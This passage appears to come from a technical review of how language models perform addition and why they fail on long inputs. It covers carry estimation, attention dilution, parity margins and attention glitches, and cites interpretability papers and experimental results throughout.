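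They then swapped the activity of one column's neurons between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons determine only the last digit, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should produce 573. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps produced exactly the expected number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

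When a swap did change the answer, it mostly changed the intended digit, which is good evidence that the columns are partly independent. But many swaps failed, and the circuits are large. In Llama 3 8B, they include about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in an average layer. The selection method picks every neuron whose activity varies with a column's digits, including any that have little influence on the answer.

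Adding 36 and 59 requires a carry. If a model handled each column separately, the units would give 5 and the tens 8, making 85 instead of 95. Baeumel and colleagues chose sums without carries for their main experiments. In a further test, they copied the units activity from 347 + 415, which requires a carry, into 347 + 231. This raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582, so the copied activity changed the last digit but did not add the carry to the tens. They infer that another part of the model handles carries.

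### Whether the accounts conflict

The four accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) links them most directly. It reports 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's total, that can be sorted into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to particular combinations of numbers, as in the rule account, and writes its output onto a circle, as in the helix account. Together, the neurons in a group give the right position on their circle, which none of them computes alone.

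Disabling these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and disabling them spread probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. The helix calculation would predict this, since the wave with period 2 is one of the waves that make 94 and 96 much less likely than 95.

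The last-digit route in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same role as the short-period circles, and its size route has that of the long-period ones. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier research, where feed-forward layers used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and attention layers used fast ones for remainders. Baeumel and colleagues found signs of further overlap in individual neurons of their digit circuits. A neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit.

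Some disagreement remains about how models compute the tens digit. On a circle with period 100, the carry needs no separate step, because 36 + 59 becomes 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn. A circuit that computes each digit separately also needs information about the carry. The swap that produced 572 favours separate digits, at least in Llama 3 8B, because a model that only picked the number ending in 2 closest to 578 would have answered 582. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers of 98 and 91 also kept their tens digit. These models may well represent numbers on circles and also have some neurons devoted to the tens digit.

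Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that could read carries and sums almost perfectly by layer 19, but individual digits only after about layer 28. This order doesn't establish that the model finds the whole sum before its digits, because each sum probe only had to distinguish ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, and the last digit is enough for that. The probes also don't show which of this information the model uses.

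*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for treating circles as the universal method. It reports the same periodic patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in the number representations of every language model examined. The patterns even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. But a pattern can be present without providing usable information. When Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text, the LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10. Yet a probe could read the last digit from the LSTM no better than chance, while it scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

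In Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that handles both text and images, circles explain much less. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) identified 22 directions in the model's activations that control the answer. Swapping the values along these directions between two prompts usually swapped the answers. The 11 most circle-like directions recovered only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

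The representation was still largely shared between text and images. When Juan and colleagues swapped directions learned from written sums with those learned from pictures of sums, the swapped directions recovered an average of 53.2% of the effect, and 91.4% after rotating and rescaling. Gemma 4 writes its answers one digit at a time, but it had already computed the second digit before writing the first. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping the parts of their representations that don't affect that digit left it unchanged and changed the second digit to the other answer's in 77.6% of cases.

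### Larger and unfamiliar numbers

Two-digit sums are few enough to test completely, so Kantamneni and Tegmark know exactly which of the 10,000 Llama-3.1-8B gets wrong with their prompt. The approximation is safe on the others as long as the prompt stays the same. They had obtained significantly worse results before adding an instruction to the bare sum. For larger numbers, the accounts lead to different expectations:

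| Account | What it predicts | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit | The estimate must stay within 5 of the sum, however large the sum is | The same features in other contexts, such as tables and references |
| Helix | New numbers work if they fall in the right place; larger ones need longer periods | Numbers left out when fitting the helix, all below 100 |
| Rule neurons | The model fails where its rules don't apply or give too little support | Correct and incorrect answers on numbers with a single token |
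| Digit circuits | New digits in a familiar column work; an extra column needs its own circuit | Swaps between three-digit sums |

An estimate within 5 of the correct sum can be off by about 5% when the sum is 95, but by only about 0.5% when it is 950. Larger sums should therefore require proportionally more precise estimates, unless the model determines the tens digit in some other way. None of the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested this prediction directly, although all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse on larger two-digit numbers.

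Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers in its range and patched in the other 20%. On these unseen numbers, the helix still did better than the general-purpose compression. The range is narrow, however. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that the model treats three-digit numbers differently.

Feucht and colleagues saw signs of a similar limit in Llama-3.1-8B. When they kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, and they suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods. Because the model reuses its addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, they could also move results between tasks. Copying the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February", two months after December. Copying the result from "six months after August" into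 an addition prompt raised the probability of both 14 and 114, which occupy the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

Better internal representations of numbers aren't enough for a model to add longer ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports models whose internal information about numbers improved but whose accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. Its probes can't fully distinguish a failure to represent the longer numbers from a failure to apply the addition procedure to them.

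## Carrying as the rounding of a noisy estimate

The experiments on short sums only partly explain the carry, which is harder to get right in longer sums. People add columns from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose each digit before writing the ones that follow. For 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, it has to start with the 6, although the hundreds column adds up to only 5, because the columns to the right carry a 1 into it.

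*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model carries by estimating how much value arrives from the columns to the right and rounding this estimate down to a whole number. The researchers studied Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B uses a separate token for every digit, so each digit of the answer has its own logits. When analysing the activations, the researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error in this analysis resulted from an earlier one.

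### The carry potential

The carry potential of a column is the combined value of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right are 23, 92 and 36. They add up to 151, which is 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. In symbols,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. Here Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

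The digits after the decimal point are the remaining digits of the correct answer, here the 51 in 651. The potential is therefore just above a whole number when these digits start with 00, and just below the next one when they start with 99.

According to Wen and colleagues, the model works with Φ plus some noise. The noise causes an error only if it changes the whole-number part of the estimate. If Φ is 1.51, any estimate of at least 1 but less than 2 gives the right carry. If Φ is 1.98, an estimate only 0.02 too high gives a carry of 2, and the digit comes out one too large.

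This leaves less room for error than the division by three, where the exact value was always half a unit from the nearest threshold. A carry potential can lie anywhere between two thresholds, or exactly on one.

In one of the paper's examples, the correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060 and the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is the seventh, a 9 that should be an 8. The correct digits after it are 899060, so the potential was about 0.1 below a whole number. The model then wrote 000 instead of 899, which kept the total close to the correct sum but made three more digits wrong.

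### How often noise causes an error

Wen and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let δ be the part of Φ after the decimal point. The carry is too low if the noise is below −δ, and too high if it is at least 1 − δ, so

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. They fitted this curve to the rate of off-by-one errors at different potentials and obtained σ ≈ 0.05 with an R² of 0.80. The observed errors were frequent near whole numbers and rare halfway between them, as the formula predicts. The first and last columns followed a different pattern.

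The table gives the formula's error rates for the fitted noise and for a tenth of it:

| Distance from the nearest whole number | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 48% | 34% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 16% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Average over evenly spread potentials | 4% | 0.4% |

The average is close to 0.8σ, so it falls in proportion to the noise. It is fair to assume that potentials are evenly spread when the numbers have random digits. Qwen3-4B always took the token with the highest logit, so it should give the same answer each time it is given the same sum. The 34% is therefore the share of such sums that it gets wrong, and repeating one sum would not reveal that rate.

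With a tenth of the noise, a test of 100 random carries would find no error about two times in three. A tester who chose 100 carries with potentials 0.002 from a whole number, where the rest of the answer starts with 998 or 002, would find about 34 errors. Random tests rarely include carries this close, since only 0.4% of evenly spread potentials are within 0.002 of a whole number. Reducing the noise narrows the zones where errors are likely, but it doesn't lower the error rate at their centres.

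Real inputs may fall near a rounding boundary more often than random ones. When three prices each end in 99 cents, the cents always add up to 2.97 dollars, which is only 0.03 below the point where the carry changes from 2 to 3. If the noise were also 0.05 for these sums, about 27% of them would have the wrong digit in the single-dollars column, although the average over random prices would still be 4%. With a tenth of the noise, these sums would almost never get that digit wrong.

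The fitted curve describes where errors occur better than how many there are. Each answer involves about ten carries, so an error rate of 4% per carry could make at most about 40% of the answers wrong, but Qwen3-4B got 72% of its answers and 13.7% of its digits wrong. Although the fit covers only off-by-one errors, these were 657 of the 705 errors at the fifth digit, so errors of other sizes are unlikely to explain the difference. The noise may vary between columns or sums, which a single σ can't represent.

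Wen and colleagues also did not measure the noise independently. They suggest that it comes partly from attention spread thinly over a long input and partly from superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Either could be true, but σ is just the value that best fits the errors. Treating the noise in each carry as independent does have some outside support, since *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that some models' mistakes on borderline carries look independent of one another.

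The same pattern of errors appeared in Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.05) and in Gemma-3-4B-IT on ten-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.07), with R² about 0.7 for both. It also appeared in a small network partway through training on addition alone. In Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rose steeply with more addends, to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula gives an average error rate of about 20%, and even the safest potential, exactly halfway between two whole numbers, produces a wrong carry 4.6% of the time.

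### Signs of the estimate in the activations

If the model estimates a carry potential, its activations should vary smoothly with that potential. Wen and colleagues plotted the final layer's activations for the fifth digit using UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, and each cluster split into strands by the true carry.

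For example, when a column's digits total 3, 13 or 23, the correct digit is 3 with no carry, 4 with a carry of 1, and 5 with a carry of 2. On the map, these sums formed a path from the cluster for 3 through the cluster for 4 to the cluster for 5, roughly in order of their carry potential. Most of the off-by-one errors lay in the gaps between clusters.

A flat map of a 2,560-dimensional space can mislead, and a simpler linear projection showed the digit clusters but not the strands. So the researchers also measured distances in the full space. They found the same ordering for most column totals, with exceptions where the digit passes from 9 to 0.

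They then tried to change the carry directly. They averaged the activations of correct 4s with a carry of 1 and of correct 5s with a carry of 2, and took the direction from the first average to the second. Adding enough of this direction to the activation for a single sum turned a 4 into a 5, and subtracting enough did the reverse. They report four examples:

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push that changed the digit |
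|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two sums with potentials near 2 needed smaller pushes. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that a continuous carry signal controls the digit. But the direction leads from activations that produce a 4 to activations that produce a 5, so a push along it should favour 5 over 4 even if the model had no such signal. The result fits just as well with the more modest conclusion that the size of the push reflects how close the logits of 4 and 5 are, and that in these four examples they were closer when the potential was near a whole number.

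Probes could read several quantities from the same activations:

| Quantity at the fifth digit | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column's total | 98.60% |
| Carry into the column | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.41% |

Most of these quantities became readable abruptly at layer 24. Information about the carry rose most sharply in the outputs of the attention layers, as expected if attention collects it from the other columns. The whole-number carry was easier to read than the continuous potential. This counts slightly against the theory, although continuous values are also harder for a probe to predict.

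The score for the correct digit suggests that the model often has the right answer available when it writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had already found that probes could read both the model's answer and the correct one in three-digit addition, whether or not the two agreed. But the two are the same whenever the model is right, so a high overall score is weak evidence about the errors. Wen and colleagues also replaced the model's digits with a probe's reading of the correct ones. This fixed 31.73% of the wrong digits, and the probe failed to recover the right digit for the rest.

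### Correcting digits with a consistency check

Wen and colleagues used the theory to build a check that runs while the model writes. One probe reads the last digit of the column's total, and another estimates the carry potential. Together they determine which digit the model should write. For example, if the column's total ends in 5 and the estimated potential is 1.51, the carry is 1 and the digit should be 6. If the model is about to write 5, the check replaces it with 6.

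Near a whole number, the second probe's estimate may also fall on the wrong side, so the check has a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, an estimate of 1.95 means the true value could be anywhere between 1.85 and 2.05. The carry could be 1 or 2, so the check accepts either 6 or 7. It replaces the model's digit only if no carry in the range would produce that digit.

| Method | Digits correct | Wrong digits fixed | Correct digits kept |
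|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | – | – |
| Replacing every digit with a probe's reading | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% |
| Consistency check, no tolerance | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% |

Without a tolerance, the check fixed more errors but also made more correct digits wrong, and the share of completely correct answers fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. With a tolerance of 0.1, that share rose to 32.4%. Telling the model that a step looked wrong and asking it to redo the step, a method taken from Sun and colleagues, lowered digit accuracy to 79.90%.

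Because of the tolerance, the check leaves digits near a threshold unchanged whether they are right or wrong, and the wrong ones are the errors the theory is about. At the fifth digit, the check fixed 96 of the 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of the 48 others (25%). As a repair method, it has no clear advantage over replacing every digit with a probe's reading. With a tolerance of 0.1, the check raised digit accuracy from 72.86% to 84.92% in Gemma-3-4B-IT and from 93.29% to 94.62% in Qwen3-8B, while replacement raised it to 84.99% and 95.47%.

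The check is more useful for locating the fault. Wen and colleagues turned off the tolerance and gave the check one true value at a time. When both values came from probes, 86.7% of digits were correct. Supplying the true column total raised this to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. The carry estimate is therefore the weaker of the two as the probes read it, but the result would be the same if the model held the carry accurately in a form the probe couldn't read.

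Some errors probably begin in the column itself. On a set of digits of which half were wrong, another probe identified the column's full total, from 0 to 27, in 89.35% of cases. This is well above chance, but a minority of mistakes could still be unrelated to carrying. All these experiments read or change only the activations, without tracing the components that produce them, so they don't identify a circuit for the carry.

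### Looking only one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose an explanation without noise, in which a model writing a digit takes account of the next column but none beyond it. When two numbers are added, this is usually enough to determine the carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are. A total of 8 or less never produces a carry, because the units can add at most 1. Only a total of 9 leaves the carry undecided. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the rule doesn't determine whether the first digit should be 3 or 4 (the correct sum is 402).

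Baeumel and colleagues assume that the rule then guesses at random. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on sets of 100 three-digit sums. When the next column decided the carry, the models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens added up to 9, the results were much worse:

| Model | Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | Tens add up to 9, no carry |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% |
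| Gemma-7B | 81% | 86% |

The rule clearly succeeds here at predicting which sums are hard. Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits in one token, made no mistakes on these two sets, but its accuracy dropped sharply on six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens must pass through the hundreds to reach the first token. In a later version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues also report finding a circuit that passes on carries from the next column, and confirming its role with interventions.

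However, the scores in the table are too good for a strict one-column limit. Guessing at random would give about 50% in both columns, and always guessing the same way would give 100% in one and 0% in the other. Both models did better, so they must have had some information about the units. When Baeumel and colleagues probed for the answer's last digit while the models wrote the first, accuracy stayed below 24%. But a rough idea of whether the units add up to 10 or more would be enough to decide on a carry, without knowing the exact digit.

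The rule's predicted accuracy for the first digit of a sum of two numbers should also be corrected, from 97.4% to 95%. Baeumel and colleagues calculated the higher figure by treating all 19 possible column totals as equally common, but with random digits, 9 is the most common total and occurs in one pair out of ten. Mistral-7B scored 94.6% and Gemma-7B 97.1%.

With more numbers, the carry can be larger and more totals leave it undecided. There are four such totals for three numbers (8, 9, 18 and 19) and nine for four numbers. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts when the researchers added more numbers, but with eight or more numbers the models did worse than predicted.

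The two explanations are similar, because looking one column ahead amounts to keeping the first term of the carry potential, r₁/10, and dropping the rest. For three numbers with random digits, the dropped terms average 0.15 in total, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the noise that Wen and colleagues fitted. A model that used only the next column and added the average for the others would get about 3.3% of carries wrong, all of them within 0.1 of a whole number. The clustering of errors near whole numbers therefore doesn't distinguish between the explanations. The fitted noise for more addends counts against a pure one-column limit. It rises to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, while the standard deviation of the dropped terms rises only to 0.058 and 0.065.

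A better test would compare sums that have the same carry potential but reach it in different ways. For example, 140 + 131 + 131 and 128 + 137 + 137 both equal 402, and both have a carry potential of 1.02 at the hundreds column. If the model rounds a noisy estimate, its error rate should be the same for both. If it uses only the next column to the right, it should get the hundreds digit right in the first sum, where the tens digits already add up to 10. In the second, the tens digits add up to 8 and carry only because the units add up to 22, so the model should often write 3 instead of 4.

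## Why longer inputs expose small errors

A model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly can get many sums of hundred-digit numbers wrong, even if it uses the same procedure for both. Length generalization is the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than those in training. Extra length can make an approximate algorithm fail for three reasons. It gives the model more chances to make a mistake, spreads the model's attention over more positions, and on some tasks shrinks the decision margin.

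### More chances to make a mistake

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues at Google asked seven models to add two random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right number anywhere. One model could run code. The other six fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

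Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways, such as by treating 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. In a borderline carry error, the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. The carry potential in these cases is within 0.1 of a whole number, so a noisy estimate of the carry would also go wrong there.

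| Model | Errors of these two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

For the borderline carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple model. Suppose that the chance of an error is p at each borderline carry, whatever happens at the others. A sum with n of them then comes out right with probability

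(1 − p)ⁿ.

With random digits, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 borderline carries. The table shows the resulting accuracy if there are no errors of other kinds:

| Digits per number | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 91% |
| 100 | 98% | 83% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 15% | almost 0 |

Each column of the table describes a single procedure that is equally reliable at every step. With p = 1%, a test of 100 two-digit sums would show no errors 68% of the time, while a test of 100 hundred-digit sums would show about 17 errors.

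If an AI model errs independently at each borderline carry with probability p, it should get exactly i of them right before its first mistake with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. To check this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. They set p to match the overall error rate. The observed counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline carry.

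This is good evidence that errors within a sum are roughly independent, but p could still rise as sums get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models' accuracy per step fell over the course of a long task, even when they were given the whole plan and only had to carry it out. Part of the decline occurred because models make more mistakes once their earlier mistakes are in the context. That part can't reduce the share of completely correct answers, since it begins only after the first mistake. Any other decline would make fewer long sums completely correct than (1 − p)ⁿ predicts when p is measured on short ones.

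Longer sums also contain longer chains of carries, but this may not explain the trend. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy generally fell as the number of digits increased and did not fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew.

Misalignments follow another pattern, which depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends in a shorter group. Its accuracy was significantly higher when the length was a multiple of three, so tests at only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.1, which seems to use similar groups, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to read one digit at a time, typically shifted a number by one place.

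### Direct answers, written reasoning and code

A model that runs a program to add numbers doesn't depend on its own approximate arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and usually wrote a short Python script. It still made some errors, either because it didn't run code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

Written reasoning replaces one difficult computation with many easier ones. The model writes definite digits after each step, which removes any internal error too small to change them. But every additional step can introduce a mistake, so the method helps only if the steps are reliable enough. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* compared three ways of prompting Qwen3-32B, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, on 35-digit sums. The model got 26% right when it answered directly, 14% when it reasoned freely,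 and 39% when it followed a procedure that handled one column at a time. If all 35 steps of that procedure were equally reliable and independent, a success rate of 97.3% per step would produce the 39%. For the other models, the procedure almost never beat the better of the other two methods.

With extended reasoning, the best models do much better. *Sketchpad* (2026) tested several models on 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits. The table lists the number correct, from the shortest sums to the longest:

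| Model | 10 digits | Second length | Third length | Fourth length | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All four models look identical at the two shortest lengths. If every failure at 1,000 digits came from a borderline carry, p would be about 0.09% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 0.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These estimates are rough because each rests on 20 sums and the errors may have other causes.

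Models multiply long numbers far more accurately when they reason in writing than when they answer directly. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit products right without writing anything down, but even the leading models it considered can't do five-digit products this way. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes on the products in *Sketchpad*, which went up to 20 digits.

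### Attention spread over more positions

To add two digits, a model first has to find them, which it does with attention heads. Each head scores every position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of what the positions contain. The conversion uses softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities.

Suppose that the right position's score is higher than all the others by s, and that the other n − 1 positions are tied. Its weight is then

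eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1).

The numerator stays fixed, while the denominator grows with every added position:

| Positions | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 99.96% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% |

A larger lead only postpones the decline. To keep the same weight, the lead has to grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the number of positions increases tenfold.

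Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove a general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). If all scores lie between m and M, the numerator of each softmax weight is at most e^M, and the denominator, which sums over all n positions, is at least n·e^m. Each weight is therefore at most e^(M − m)/n, which tends to zero as n grows. They also show that the scores in a standard transformer are bounded in this way, because the input tokens come from a finite vocabulary and every layer turns a bounded set of activations into another bounded set, however long the text is.

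How soon this matters depends on the spread M − m. When the researchers gave the small language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.69 across its attention heads. A head with that spread can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention in such a file. The widest spread was 14.78, which allows a weight of up to 99.8%. Dilution is a risk for heads that have to pick out one item, but it is harmless in heads that average over many tokens.

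Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its properties. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. They then sharpened the softmax by an amount that depended on how widely the attention was spread. This raised accuracy only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. Sharpening is of limited use when the wrong item has the highest score, and they note that choosing the highest-scoring item outright would then lower accuracy.

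A small weight on the right position can be enough if the other positions contribute nothing. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives an example in which they do contribute. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. In one of the paper's hypothetical networks, the first symbol has a relative weight of eᶜ, where c is its lead in score, and every other symbol has a relative weight of 1. With c = 5, the first symbol's weight is about 148. The network classifies every string of up to 100 symbols correctly, but it gets a 1 followed by 150 zeros wrong because the zeros have a combined weight of 150.

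Trained networks behaved similarly. Those trained only on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the first symbol received in the long ones. Chiang and Cholak then multiplied all attention scores by the logarithm of n, so that the gaps between scores grow with length, and the trained networks made no errors at 1,000 symbols. The same change raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 11.4 to 12.4 in machine translation when they trained on short sentences and tested on longer ones.

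Averaging over more positions also changes the activations that later layers receive. The average of many values varies less than the average of a few, and *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) measured this drop in variance in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. On a long text, later layers therefore receive activations unlike those in training, even if every word is familiar. Rescaling the output of the attention layers reduced this shift but did not remove it, and improved accuracy on two lookup tasks.

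### Correct answers with vanishing margins

On some tasks, a network can answer correctly at every input length even though its margin tends to zero as inputs get longer. The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the correct answer. Yet Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one symbol moves a transformer's final activations by at most a constant divided by the string's length.

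Suppose the network answers "odd" when its score is above zero. Two strings that differ in one symbol must have scores on opposite sides of zero for both answers to be correct. These scores can differ by at most C/n for some constant C, so neither can be further than C/n from zero. A single score s is equivalent to logits of s for "odd" and 0 for "even", so when the answer is correct, the decision margin is the score's distance from zero.

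This restricts the network's confidence but not its accuracy. Chiang and Cholak demonstrated the difference by choosing a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity exactly:

1. The first attention layer attends to all positions equally, which gives k/n, the share of positions that hold a 1.
2. The next layer marks the position whose number is k. The mark has a height of 1/n.
3. Two more attention heads look for the mark, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones. The difference between their results is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

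For even n, the margin is always less than 2/n²:

| Length n | Largest possible margin | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 50.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 50.00005% |

When the researchers ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, it made no errors.

The network needs nearly exact arithmetic to do this. One of its weights has to equal 1 for the count in the first step to be right. If the weight is 1.002 instead, a string with 100 ones appears to contain 100.2, and the network still answers correctly. A string with 500 ones appears to contain 501, so the network answers "odd" instead of "even". In this construction, the error in the weight has to stay below 1/(2k) for a string with k ones, so a 0.2% error is harmless for strings with fewer than 250 ones but causes wrong answers for some strings with more. Coarse rounding has a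 similar effect. If the network stores its activations in bfloat16, 500/1,000 and 501/1,000 both become 0.5, and the difference between the two counts is lost.

Chiang and Cholak prove that an idealised version of layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations to a fixed size, can bring such a network's probability of the correct answer as close to 100% as desired at every input length. However, the step enlarges an error in the tiny score by the same factor as the score itself. An equally tiny error earlier in the computation could therefore still reverse the answer, even though the final margin would be large.

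Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn parity from examples, despite trying many settings. The output is so sensitive to that one weight that training would have to set it very precisely, which may explain the failure. A network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored bit avoids the shrinking margin.

### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

The simplest memory task is to store one bit and recall it later. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns this task into a language with three instructions: write, ignore and read. A bit follows each instruction, and the bit after "read" must match the one after the latest "write". After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the correct answer is 0.

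The researchers trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". On new strings of the same kind, the models appeared perfect. The researchers then tested them on strings of the same length with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the bit to recall is usually much further back. The chance that the latest "write" is more than 100 instructions back is about 1 in 38,000 late in a training string, but about 37% late in a 98% "ignore" string. The transformers answered most of these reads correctly but made scattered errors, which the researchers call attention glitches. An LSTM, which carries a memory from one symbol to the next, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, though it was trained on a twentieth as many examples.

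Diluted attention is one plausible cause, but it can't be the only one. The transformers also made errors on strings with just 10% "ignore" instructions, where the bit to recall is usually close by. When Liu and colleagues trained models to concentrate their attention, errors became about ten times rarer but didn't disappear. Some of these models gave nearly all their attention to the wrong "write". In all, they trained 10,625 transformers with different settings. The most effective remedy by far was to include the rare kinds of string in training, but even then 19 of 25 runs produced detected errors.

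Larger language models that learned the task from examples in the prompt also made occasional errors, which became more frequent in longer strings. Liu and colleagues suggest that glitches cause some of the reasoning mistakes that ordinary language models make, but they did not test this.

### Models that differ only beyond the training lengths

If small internal errors matter only on long inputs, two models can perform equally well on short inputs but very differently on long ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, observed this in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits. To make the task easier, they had the models write the units first, so that each carry was known before it was needed, and labelled every digit to help the model match it with the corresponding one. They also used a position encoding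 suited to long inputs and varied the position numbers during training.

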